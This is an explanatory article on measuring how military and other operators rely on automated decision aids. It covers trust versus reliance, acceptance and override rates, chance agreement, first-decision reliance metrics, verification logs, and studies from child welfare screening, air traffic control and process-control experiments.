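# Measuring operator reliance on military AI: interaction logs and trust questionnaires

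## Trust, reliance and what an interaction log records

Armed forces use software to find vehicles in aerial imagery, classify radar and sonar contacts, and warn crews of faults and threats. In many of these jobs, a human operator still makes the decision, with the output of the software (the "aid") on the screen. To find out how far operators depend on the aid, evaluators can read the interaction log, a time-stamped record of what the aid showed and what the operator did, or give operators a questionnaire about how much they trust the aid. The log records behaviour, whereas the questionnaire, if it works, measures an attitude. The two often disagree, and some of the confusion about why comes from people using "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably.

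### An attitude and a behaviour

The usual definition of trust comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An analyst would not need trust if they could check every label instantly, or if a wrong label had no consequences for them. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review written partly at the US Air Force Academy, adds that trust is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it directly and every measure of it is an inference.

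Reliance is the behaviour of letting the aid's output, or lack of output, determine what one decides or does. Some authors call this dependence. Delegation is handing the aid a task on one's own initiative, for instance by switching on an automatic tracker.

Lee and See connect trust to reliance with a four-step chain from social psychology. Beliefs about the aid shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so other factors can intervene between them. An operator may trust an aid and mean to use it, then find that there is no time to engage it or that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance without affecting trust. Any combination of trust and reliance is therefore possible, as these invented cases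 show.

| | High reliance | Low reliance |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | A radar operator thinks well of the track classifier and passes its identifications on unchecked. | A drone pilot thinks well of the automatic landing mode but lands by hand because squadron rules require it. |
| **Low trust** | An air-defence operator doubts the threat classifier but, with a missile seconds away, has no time to work without it. | An analyst who has seen the aid mislabel farm vehicles ignores it and classifies everything from the imagery. |

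The air-defence operator's log would show near-total acceptance, and an evaluator who took acceptance for trust would mistakenly conclude that the crew was happy with the system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that with AI advice in general, a person may think little of a system and still have to rely on it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, criticises researchers for often treating trust and reliance as if they correlated perfectly. She reviews the data and finds the link too weak to use either as a measure of the other.

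### Where trust comes from

A trust score also combines different kinds of influence. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* summarises a model in which Hoff and Bashir sort these influences into three layers.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes it as a stable trait that exists before any contact with the system and varies with factors such as age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances at the time. The same analyst may trust an aid less in haze than at noon, or rely on it more when unsure of their own visual judgment. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. Some of it forms before first use, from a briefing or from what the last crew said, and the rest grows or shrinks as the operator works with the aid.

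Lee and See report that a person's disposition to trust matters most early on, when they have little else to go by. A trust score from an analyst's first week may therefore reflect the analyst's temperament more than the aid, while the same score a year later may be based on thousands of labels. A trusting disposition also does not reliably produce careless behaviour. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures. Those who scored low caught only 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect.

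### Alerts and silence

Many military aids raise alerts rather than label things, and an operator can depend on either an alert or its absence. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguished the two responses. Compliance is acting on an alert, and reliance is taking no action because there has been no alert. "Reliance on the all-clear" is a safer name for the second, because "reliance" also has a broader meaning. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor. A pilot complies by acting when the warning lights up, and relies on the all-clear by never thinking about ice while it stays dark.

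In principle, compliance should depend on how many of the aid's alerts are correct, and reliance on how many of its all-clears are. In practice, the accuracy of the alerts can affect both. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students search blurred grids of digits for a 3, with a red cue for "threat" and a green one for "no threat". They measured how far each cue shifted a student's readiness to report a target, compared with blocks without cues. In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. Students relied on these cues when red cues were right 95% of the time, but not when red cues were right only 75% of the time. The accuracy of the green cues did not affect compliance with the red ones.

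These participants were students doing a simple task, and trained crews may behave differently. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues studied a setting closer to military use in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Their participants flew a simulated drone with no fault monitor, a perfect one, or one that was 60% reliable and prone to either false alerts or misses. The researchers tracked eye movements to see where participants directed their attention, and the results fitted the distinction between the two responses. An evaluator who counts only what operators do after an alert therefore measures only one of the two ways they depend on the aid.

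### A worked example

In an invented example, an imagery analyst reviews 1,000 vehicle detections. An aid labels each one military or civilian, and the analyst confirms or changes the label. The aid matches ground truth, the best later determination of what was there, in 90% of cases. The analyst working alone would match it in 85%. Their errors are assumed to be independent, so the analyst is no more likely to misjudge a vehicle that the aid mislabels than any other. The cases then divide as follows.

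| | Analyst alone would be right | Analyst alone would be wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aid right** | 765 | 135 | 900 |
| **Aid wrong** | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

With only two labels, the aid and the unaided analyst disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 220 times if their errors are independent. That count is probably too high, because haze and camouflage make vehicles harder for both to label. If the analyst also mislabeled every vehicle that the aid mislabeled, they would disagree only 50 times.

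An analyst who always takes the aid's label makes 900 correct decisions. One who ignores it makes 850, and one who always knew whether to believe the aid or their own judgment would make 985. A tester therefore cannot tell from the aid's 90% accuracy how the pair will do. Patton notes that operators often make the pair less accurate than the automation alone because they reject good recommendations. Wiczorek and her colleagues also found that, in all four of their groups, students with cues distinguished targets from non-targets less well than the cues alone would have.

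Testing the pair's joint accuracy helps, but it is not enough either. Suppose the unit moves to a region where the aid is right only 70% of the time, while the analysts' unaided accuracy stays the same. The analyst who always follows the aid drops from 900 correct to 700, and the one who ignores it stays at 850. The original test ranked the two in the wrong order for the new posting, and only a measure of reliance would have revealed the risk beforehand. Civilian accidents have followed this pattern. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene.

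### What it means to have relied

An analyst relied on the aid in a given case if a different output from the aid would have led to a different decision. Suppose the aid labels a truck military and the analyst confirms. If the analyst saw a gun mount and would have called the truck military whatever the label, there was no reliance. If the analyst glanced at the label and would have confirmed "civilian" just as readily, the analyst relied on the aid. The log entry is the same in both cases.

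In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) say that the AI caused a decision if the person would have decided otherwise without it. Their test compares decisions made with and without the aid, whereas reliance is about whether a different output would have changed the decision. Without the aid, the analyst who only glanced at the label might have studied the truck properly and still called it military. In that case the AI did not cause the decision by Lehner and Yeo's test, even though the analyst relied on it completely. The AI can also cause a decision without the analyst relying on its label, as when the box around a vehicle draws the analyst's eye to something they would have missed and they then judge it without regard to the label.

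Their comparison shows that a small change in accuracy can hide many changed decisions. In their illustration, which uses made-up figures for cancer screening, the AI raises the clinician's accuracy from 76.5% to 80%, but it changes 19.5% of all decisions, 11.5% for the better and 8% for the worse.

Experimenters get at reliance by asking people for their own judgement first and showing them the aid's afterwards. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the level of reliance on that basis as

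γ = Pr[ a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H ]

where a is the final decision, y^AI the aid's recommendation and y^H the person's own. In words, it is the probability that the person goes with the aid, given that the two differ. Where they agree, the measure has no value at all. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the reason: nobody can tell whether the person followed the aid or simply held the same view. In the worked example that leaves 220 informative cases out of 1,000. The other 780 may well contain reliance, but the decisions alone cannot reveal it.

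### When reliance is appropriate

Appropriate reliance means using the aid's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* sets out four possible outcomes when the person and the aid disagree, and these apply directly to the worked example. In 135 cases, the aid is right and the analyst's first view is wrong, so switching to the aid's label is correct reliance on the AI and refusing to switch is under-reliance. In the other 85, the analyst's first view is right, so keeping it is correct and switching is over-reliance.

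This definition depends on ground truth, which the analyst does not have at the time. Someone who cannot tell the 135 cases from the 85 does best by following the aid in all 220, yet the outcome-based count records 85 instances of over-reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes grading the strategy instead, so that deferring to the aid is appropriate when one can expect it to do better than oneself, however the single case turns out.

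Guo and colleagues compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They attribute part of the person's shortfall to following the aid too often or too seldom overall, and the rest to following it in the wrong cases. An operator who misjudges how good the aid is may need only its accuracy figures. One who knows the figures but still picks the wrong cases needs other help, perhaps a better display or a prompt to think before answering. The outcome-based count is still easier to make from a log that includes ground truth, and it is useful across many decisions, but each "over-reliance" it records is not necessarily a lapse of judgement.

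### What a log entry holds

A typical entry for one detection might look like this, again with invented values.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and image | Detection 412, frame 93 |
| Aid and software version | Vehicle labeller 3.2 |
| Aid's output | Military, confidence 0.87 |
| Time the output appeared | 02:06:31 |
| Operator and shift | Analyst 7, night shift |
| Verification actions (steps taken to check the output) | Raw image open from 02:06:33 to 02:06:36 |
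| Operator's response | Confirmed |
| Time of response | 02:06:38 |
| Ground truth, added later | Civilian |

An evaluator can calculate from the log that the analyst took seven seconds to respond and had the raw image open for three of them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that studies of AI advice usually treat reliance as a choice between accepting and rejecting the output. The log's response field records that choice directly.

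The analyst confirmed a wrong label for detection 412, but this may not have been over-reliance, because in 15 of the aid's 100 errors the analyst would have made the same mistake alone. To tell whether this was one of them, the evaluator would need to know which label the analyst would have chosen without the aid. Establishing reliance in the strict sense would require the analyst's response to the opposite label. The log contains neither, because the analyst never labeled this detection unaided or saw it with the opposite label.

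An operator's later account of what they would have decided without the AI is weak evidence of reliance. Lehner and Yeo expect experts to overrate their unaided accuracy, and hindsight makes errors look easier to avoid than they were. Evaluators therefore have to infer reliance from patterns across many log entries, along with anything else the log recorded about how the operator reached each decision.

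Reliance on the aid's all-clear is even harder to identify from this log, because the log opens an entry only when the aid detects a vehicle. If the aid misses a vehicle and the analyst never looks at that area because nothing marked it, the log has no entry to examine.

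## Acceptance and override rates

The simplest measure from an interaction log is the acceptance rate, the share of the aid's outputs that the operator confirmed. The override rate is the share that the operator rejected or changed.

acceptance rate = outputs confirmed ÷ outputs shown

override rate = outputs rejected or changed ÷ outputs shown

Acceptance and override rates add up to 100% only if the operator answers every time. Suppose an analyst gets 1,000 labels in a week, confirms 900, changes 60 and leaves 40 unanswered. The acceptance rate is 90% of the labels shown, but almost 94% of the labels answered. Some software fills in the missing answers. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) ran a simulation that treated any X-ray image left unanswered for 20 seconds as a bag without a weapon. Under that rule,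 an operator who didn't respond would appear to agree with every all-clear.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as an override. For example, an analyst might keep the label "military" but redraw a badly placed box around the vehicle. This corrects the aid's output, though perhaps not in a way that matters to the evaluation.

### Agreement by chance

A high acceptance rate looks like heavy reliance. But two competent judges of the same image will agree most of the time even if neither knows what the other thinks. In the example of 1,000 vehicles, the aid is right in 90% of cases and the analyst alone would be right in 85%. If their errors are independent, they give the same label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in this share of cases:

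0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78

An analyst could cover the aid's label, judge every vehicle from the imagery, and press whichever button matched that judgement. The log would show a 78% acceptance rate even though the analyst never relied on the aid.

Now suppose the log shows 94%. A simple model is that the analyst adopts the aid's answer unexamined in some share s of cases and judges the rest independently, agreeing with the aid in 78% of those. Then

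0.94 = s + (1 − s) × 0.78

s = (0.94 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) = 0.73

So the analyst takes the aid's word for it in 73% of cases. The model also gives the share of the aid's errors that get through. The analyst confirms every error among the unexamined cases and 15% of the errors among the others:

0.73 + 0.27 × 0.15 = 0.77

Of the aid's 100 wrong labels, the analyst confirms 77.

A better analyst, who is right 95% of the time alone, would agree with the aid by chance in 86% of cases. The same 94% acceptance rate then implies that this analyst adopts the aid's label without examining it in 57% of cases and accepts 59% of the aid's errors. An evaluator who compared only acceptance rates would see no difference between the two analysts, although the weaker one lets through 18 more wrong labels per thousand vehicles.

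The 73% could also come from an analyst who looks carefully at every vehicle, forms a view, and then defers to the aid in 160 of the 220 cases where they disagree. That share is the level of reliance as Guo and colleagues define it. The acceptance rate is the same for this analyst as for one who never looks at the image.

The estimate of 77 errors also assumes that the analyst gives way at random. An analyst who quickly accepts the aid's labels on clear images and studies the hazy ones may do much better. With 94% acceptance there are 60 overrides. If all of them fall on the aid's errors, 40 errors remain and the pair is right 960 times. If they all fall on correct labels, the aid's 100 errors all remain and the pair is right only 840 times. The random case gives about 886, which is still worse than the 900 that the aid would get with nobody checking it. The lower limit of 40 confirmed errors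 is useful because it holds however the analyst works, since 60 overrides can correct at most 60 of the 100 errors.

### When the analyst and the aid make the same mistakes

In practice the two sets of errors probably overlap, which changes the estimate. The table below varies how many of the aid's 100 errors the analyst would also have made alone, while keeping the analyst's unaided accuracy at 85% and the acceptance rate at 94%.

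| Aid's errors that the analyst would also make | Agreement with no reliance | Labels adopted unexamined | Aid's errors confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (independent errors) | 78% | 73% | 77 |
| 40 | 83% | 65% | 79 |
| 70 | 89% | 45% | 84 |
| 95 | 94% | 0% | 95 |

As the overlap grows, the estimate of reliance falls and the number of confirmed errors rises. In the last row, the analyst judges every vehicle independently but still confirms 95 of the aid's 100 errors, because the analyst made the same mistakes without help. An evaluator who assumed that the two sets of errors were independent would wrongly conclude that the analyst adopted 73% of the labels without examining them. The evaluator might then tell the analyst to look harder at the image, which would do little, when a second sensor might help a lot.

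Correlated errors therefore bias the simple formula's estimate of reliance upwards. To correct for this, an evaluator needs to have analysts label some images without the aid and compare their labels with ground truth, which shows how often they are right and on which images they go wrong. The reliance estimate also goes out of date, because acceptance can drift over months of use.

The number of possible labels has a smaller effect on chance agreement. If the aid had to name one of ten vehicle types, the aid and the analyst could both be wrong and still disagree, so chance agreement would be between 76.5% and 78%.

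### Alerts and all-clears

For an aid that raises alerts, a single acceptance rate would mix two different responses. Chavaillaz and colleagues calculate them separately:

compliance = alerts after which the operator reported a target ÷ all alerts

reliance on the all-clear = all-clears after which the operator reported no target ÷ all all-clears

Researchers compared 30 certified airport screeners with 30 students. Each person looked for guns and knives in 265 X-ray images of cabin bags, about half of which contained a weapon. Half of each group had an aid that they could set to mark the whole bag, frame the suspicious object, or give no support. The aid never missed a weapon, so its all-clears were always right. The researchers put the reliability of its alerts at 75%.

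The screeners complied with 76% of alerts and relied on 96% of all-clears, compared with 58% and 88% for the students. The screeners seem to have depended on the aid more. The researchers suggest that they also had a better sense of its reliability, since their rates were close to the true figures of 75% for alerts and 100% for all-clears.

But the aid made no measurable difference to how well the screeners distinguished bags with a weapon from bags without one. Their average score on d′, a measure of this ability, was 2.33 with the aid and 2.29 without it. Students, who had a lower compliance rate, improved more, from 1.15 without the aid to 1.49 with it.

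The screeners' skill may explain much of this. Based on the published averages for people who worked without the aid, screeners would have reported a weapon in about 76% of the bags that held one, and students in about 48%. Screeners would have correctly passed about 94% of the bags without a weapon, and students about 89%. The aid gave the all-clear only for bags without a weapon, so the rates of 96% and 88% for reliance on the all-clear are close to what the two groups would have produced unaided. These are rough estimates from group averages, and the people with and without the aid were different people. Even so, they give little reason to think that the 96% measures dependence on the aid.

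Both screeners and students were more willing to report a weapon if they had the aid than if they did not. This effect is visible only because the experiment included a group without the aid. The samples were small. The compliance figures cover 15 students but only 12 screeners, because three other screeners mostly worked with the aid giving no support. The researchers also note that guns and knives are easy targets for trained screeners, who might rely on an aid more when looking for explosives.

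### Recording a first decision

Experimenters avoid much of this guesswork when they ask participants for a decision before showing the aid's answer. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, most published between 2023 and 2025, and 20 of them used this sequence.

The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The table shows two ways of judging them, following Raees and Papangelis. The last column applies the scheme to the analyst with the 94% acceptance rate. It assumes that errors are independent and that the analyst judges every vehicle first, then switches to the aid's label in 73% of disagreements and is no more likely to switch when the aid is right.

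| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Judged by the final decision | Judged by whether the person switched | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | 37 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | 98 |
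| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | 62 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | 23 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | 765 |

The fourth column shows the older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. It needs only the advice, the final decision and ground truth, so an evaluator can apply it to an ordinary log. It is weak in the first and last rows. It counts the 15 cases where the analyst and the advice were both wrong from the start as over-reliance, though the analyst would have made those mistakes anyway. It also counts 765 cases as appropriate reliance, though the analyst may not have relied on the advice in them.

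The fifth column leaves those cases out. Raees and Papangelis trace its approach to a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues. Ten of the 22 experiments used that approach, ten used the traditional view, and two followed a scheme that Cabitza and colleagues proposed, which labels all eight combinations by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision.

The table below gives the commonly used formulas for several measures based on these counts. The last column gives the number of experiments in the review that reported each measure.

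| Measure | Formula | This analyst | Experiments (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the aid ÷ all decisions | 940 ÷ 1,000 = 94% | 8 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the aid's answer ÷ first decisions that differed from it | 160 ÷ 220 = 73% | 8 |
| Over-reliance | Right first decisions changed to wrong ones on the aid's advice ÷ first decisions that differed | 62 ÷ 220 = 28% | 13 |
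| Under-reliance | Wrong final decisions despite right advice ÷ first decisions that differed | 37 ÷ 220 = 17% | 8 |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first decision and right advice | 98 ÷ 135 = 73% | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first decisions kept ÷ cases with a right first decision and wrong advice | 23 ÷ 85 = 27% | 9 |

The agreement fraction is another name for the acceptance rate. It is the only measure in the table that an evaluator can calculate from an ordinary log, because the other formulas all require the operator's first decision.

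"Over-reliance" is the term that needs the most care. For this analyst, the table gives a rate of 28%, as a share of all disagreements. The rate is 73% as a share of the 85 cases in which the analyst was right and the aid wrong. Under the traditional view, which divides the number of wrong labels the analyst accepted by the total number of wrong labels, it is 77%. All three figures describe the same person's work, so an over-reliance rate reported without its denominator is nearly useless for comparing systems.

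Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are most informative together. For this analyst they add up to 100%, as they do for anyone who switches to the aid's answer equally often whether the aid is right or wrong. An analyst who also switched 160 times, but made the best possible choice of when to switch, would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 71% on relative self-reliance. Both analysts would have an acceptance rate of 94%.

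Reporting only relative AI reliance or only relative self-reliance can mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared three conditions: explanations that included examples, explanations that gave only the features behind the AI's answer, and no explanation. Relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher with examples than with features alone. Relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. The ranges are wide, but they suggest that examples made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer, both when it was right and when it was wrong. A developer who reported only the first result could present the examples as an improvement.

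Measures that combine cases of right and wrong advice have a similar problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-language explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, but there was no sign that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. When most advice is right, following it more often is enough to raise the combined score.

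### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues measure how much each of these failings costs. They take the score of their ideal decision-maker, R, and the score the person actually achieved, B. They then calculate R^m, the best score possible for someone who follows the aid exactly as often as this person does. The formulas are

reliance loss = (R − R^m) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (R^m − B) ÷ Δ

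where Δ is the most that combining the two judgements could add, meaning the gap between R and the better of two simple policies, always following the aid or always following the human.

In the running example, R is 985 and always following the aid gives 900, so Δ is 85. The analyst who follows the aid in 160 disagreements chosen at random ends up with 886. Choosing those 160 cases perfectly would give 960. The reliance loss is therefore (985 − 960) ÷ 85, or 29%, and the discrimination loss is (960 − 886) ÷ 85, or 87%. Together they exceed 100% because the analyst does worse than the aid alone. Most of the loss comes from following the aid in the wrong cases, so getting this analyst to accept less often would not address the main problem.

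Judging whether an acceptance rate is too high requires some idea of what a well-informed operator could have known. To score 985, an analyst would have to be able to tell in every disagreement whether the aid was right. Such an analyst would follow the aid in 135 of the 220 disagreements, or 61%, and by that standard one who follows it in 73% over-relies. But if nothing in the images distinguishes the aid's good calls from its bad ones, the best policy is to follow the aid every time, and the analyst at 73% under-relies.

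Guo and colleagues face this difficulty in their calculations because almost every case in an experiment is unique. They use an upper limit for the ideal score, which treats each case as if its outcome were knowable, and check their conclusions against a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases.

They then reanalyse three published experiments. In the first, Lai and Tan had people try to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help, and used the acceptance rate as a measure of trust. The reanalysis found that the AI alone outperformed people in every condition, so human judgement could add almost nothing. Telling people how accurate the AI was and showing them a heatmap of the words behind its answer led to similar reliance losses, but people who were told the accuracy lost less through poor discrimination.

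In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues used questions from the American law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. They suspected that explanations had failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it reduced their performance far more.

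In the third experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the question, while others made their own prediction before seeing it. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but Guo and colleagues found that those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking people to decide first changes how they use the aid, so a rate measured that way may not describe the same operators on an ordinary shift.

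The framework has limits that matter for military aids. It treats every decision as a choice between the aid's answer and the operator's, which suits a label such as "military" or "civilian" but not a position estimate that the operator can adjust. Discrimination loss can also arise because operators misjudge either the aid or their own ability, and the formula does not separate these causes.

### Evidence from working systems

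Deployed systems seldom record the operator's judgement before the aid's label appears, because the label is usually on the screen when the operator first sees the case. Asking for an unaided judgement every time would use up much of the time the aid saves. Some experiments do record one, but of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, most of them paid online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Two studies of civilian professionals show what evaluators can learn from ordinary records.

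The first is from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. The county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to score the risk to the child from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault gave some calls the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) used this fault to examine whether workers followed wrong scores. The researchers could compare the score a worker saw with the score the tool should have given for the same call.

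A study of a child welfare tool found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) points to a likely reason. The fault affected information about a family's previous contact with child welfare services, and workers could look up the correct information in other data systems.

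A software fault provides better evidence of reliance than an override rate does, because it changes the aid's output but leaves the case as it was. This comes close to the comparison in the strict definition of reliance. A military unit that discovered a fault could make a similar comparison if it had kept the original images and the labels that the analysts saw. It could run the corrected software on the same images and check whether analysts had been more likely to override the labels that the fault had changed.

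But the result may not carry over to a harder setting. Many of the wrong scores in Allegheny were only slightly wrong, and the call workers had another source of information. An imagery analyst who has only the image that misled the aid is less able to catch the error. The call workers also had no button to confirm a risk score. They either investigated the call or did not, so the researcher has to decide which choice counts as following a score of 12. In the experiment on re-arrest, people did not use a consistent rule to turn their probability estimates into yes-or-no decisions, so the researcher's choice could affect the result.

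The second study concerns alerts that warn air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined aircraft tracks and system records for 495 alerts at American control centres to find out whether frequent false alerts led controllers to ignore real ones. Of these alerts, 45% were false, and the share at individual centres ranged from 28% to 58%.

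Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded and had nothing left to do when it came, so an unanswered alert was not necessarily a sign of distrust.

A compliance rate would misrepresent this behaviour. In an invented shift with 100 alerts, 45 are false. The controller ignores all the false alerts, acts on 35 of the true ones, and has already dealt with the other 20 conflicts before their alerts appear. The formula gives a compliance rate of 35%, yet the controller has handled every real conflict. The 20 early actions also show that the controller was not relying on the all-clear, since they spotted those conflicts while the system was silent. A log that begins when each alert appears would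 show no response to those 20 alerts and no reason why. Evaluators therefore need a record of what the operator did in the minutes before each alert as well as after it.

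## Verification actions and time spent on raw sensor data

Verification actions, such as opening the raw image, zooming in or calling up another sensor, leave time-stamped entries in the log. Evaluators can often use these entries to distinguish an analyst who studies every vehicle from one who has the same acceptance rate but never looks. Raw-data dwell is the time the analyst spends looking at the sensor data the aid used to make the label. Both measures show more about how the analyst reached a decision than the decision itself does, but evaluators have to choose what counts as a check and how much checking to expect.

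### What counts as a check

Suppose a unit's procedure requires an analyst to verify a vehicle label using both the raw image and an infrared view of the same spot. The table shows four invented detections, with times in seconds after the label appeared. Detection 412 is from the earlier log entry.

| Detection | Raw image open | Infrared view open | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 2 to 5 | Never | 7 |
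| 413 | 1 to 9 | 9 to 13 | 15 |
| 414 | Never | Never | 2 |
| 415 | 6 to 10 | Never | 4 |

The analyst opened at least one view for three of the four labels, which gives a verification rate of 75%. But the analyst checked detection 415 only after deciding, so that check cannot have informed the decision. Counting only checks made before the decision lowers the rate to 50%, and counting only those that were also complete lowers it to 25%. An evaluator can also count individual views. Four complete checks would have required eight views, and the analyst opened three of them before deciding, or 37.5%.

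All of these figures are correct, but "the verification rate" could refer to any of them unless the evaluator defines it. Dwell time also needs a definition. The raw image was open for an average of 3.75 seconds across all labels, or 5 seconds across only the labels for which the analyst opened it.

Averages also don't show how the checks were distributed. A completeness score of 50% could mean that the analyst fully checked half the labels, or that they opened only one of the two views for every label. If decoys look like real vehicles in the image and only the infrared view shows that their engines are cold, an analyst who always stops at the image will miss all of them.

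A count of verification actions that starts when the aid labels something also misses any checks made earlier. Some analysts look over a scene before the aid has labelled anything in it, like the air traffic controllers who changed an aircraft's course before the alert. This is about the best check there is, because the aid's labels cannot have influenced it.

### A task where the full check is known

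To score completeness, evaluators need a list of what a full check requires. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey introduced a laboratory method built around such a list, and their Berlin group used it in several later experiments. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes a close variant. The steps are as follows.

1. Participants learn to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft and to diagnose its faults by hand, using tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent values.
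2. The experimenters work out which readings an operator would need in order to verify each possible diagnosis.
3. Participants then get an aid that raises an alarm when a fault occurs and names the cause, such as a blocked valve. The experimenters warn them that it can fail and tell them to cross-check it.
4. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and disappears again after 10 seconds. Nobody can look at a reading without leaving a log entry.
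5. For each fault, the experimenters count how many of the listed readings the participant opened before ordering a repair, and divide by the number on the list. The score runs from 0 for no check to 1 for a full one.
6. After a series of correct diagnoses, the aid gives a wrong one that the readings contradict. The experimenters record who orders the wrong repair.

If a diagnosis needs four readings and the participant opens three, the score is 0.75. The researchers call the shortfall of 0.25 complacency.

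*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants in the original experiment followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked it properly, and participants who had never seen the aid fail checked less.

The variant with Elepfandt had 23 usable participants, all engineering students. On average they opened 60% of the relevant readings, and 74% of the participants followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. How much they had checked earlier largely distinguished those who caught the error from those who missed it. Over the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, participants who later caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings, and those who later missed it had opened 49%.

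Field evaluators seldom know at the time which of the aid's outputs are wrong, but this result suggests that they can learn something about an operator's exposure to the aid's errors from how the operator handles its correct outputs. Only about six people caught the error, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The increase from 21% to 74% between two similar experiments is also a reason not to apply either figure to a military unit. Nobody in the second experiment had seen a wrong diagnosis during training, which may explain part of the gap.

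Bahner and colleagues also measured checking while the aid was silent, by counting the readings that participants opened per minute in the two minutes before each fault. Half the participants had experienced two faults in training that the aid failed to announce, and the other half had only heard that this could happen. The experienced group opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 18% of the experienced group also overlooked it, compared with 80% of the others.

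The experienced group had become warier when the aid reported nothing, but they checked its diagnoses no more than the others did. Evaluators therefore need to count checks made after an output separately from checks made when there is none. An imagery log could supply the second count if it recorded which areas the analyst viewed without a prompt from the aid.

However, participants who missed the first unannounced fault had not opened detectably fewer readings during silent periods than those who noticed it. With 23 people, a real difference could easily have gone undetected, but the experiment provides no evidence that the click rate identifies individuals at risk of missing such faults.

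### Opening the data and still following the aid

Manzey and colleagues narrowed the list of readings from those useful for checking a diagnosis to those strictly necessary. Simple faults needed two readings, faults of medium complexity needed three or four, and the hardest faults needed two readings plus two interventions in the system to see how it responded.

The study divided 56 engineering students equally into four groups. One group worked without an aid. The other three had aids that gave only a diagnosis, gave a diagnosis with a list of actions, or carried out the whole repair once the participant confirmed. Over three 40-minute blocks in which the diagnoses were correct, participants opened progressively fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, but they kept opening an average of 93.5% of the necessary ones.

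Completeness fell as the checks took more effort, from 97.6% for the simple faults to 91.1% for the hardest. With the hardest faults, participants whose aid did the whole repair completed fewer of the steps than the other groups. Most of them opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions. A score based only on opened readings would not have shown this, just as a log of opened images would not show that an analyst has stopped asking for a second sensor pass.

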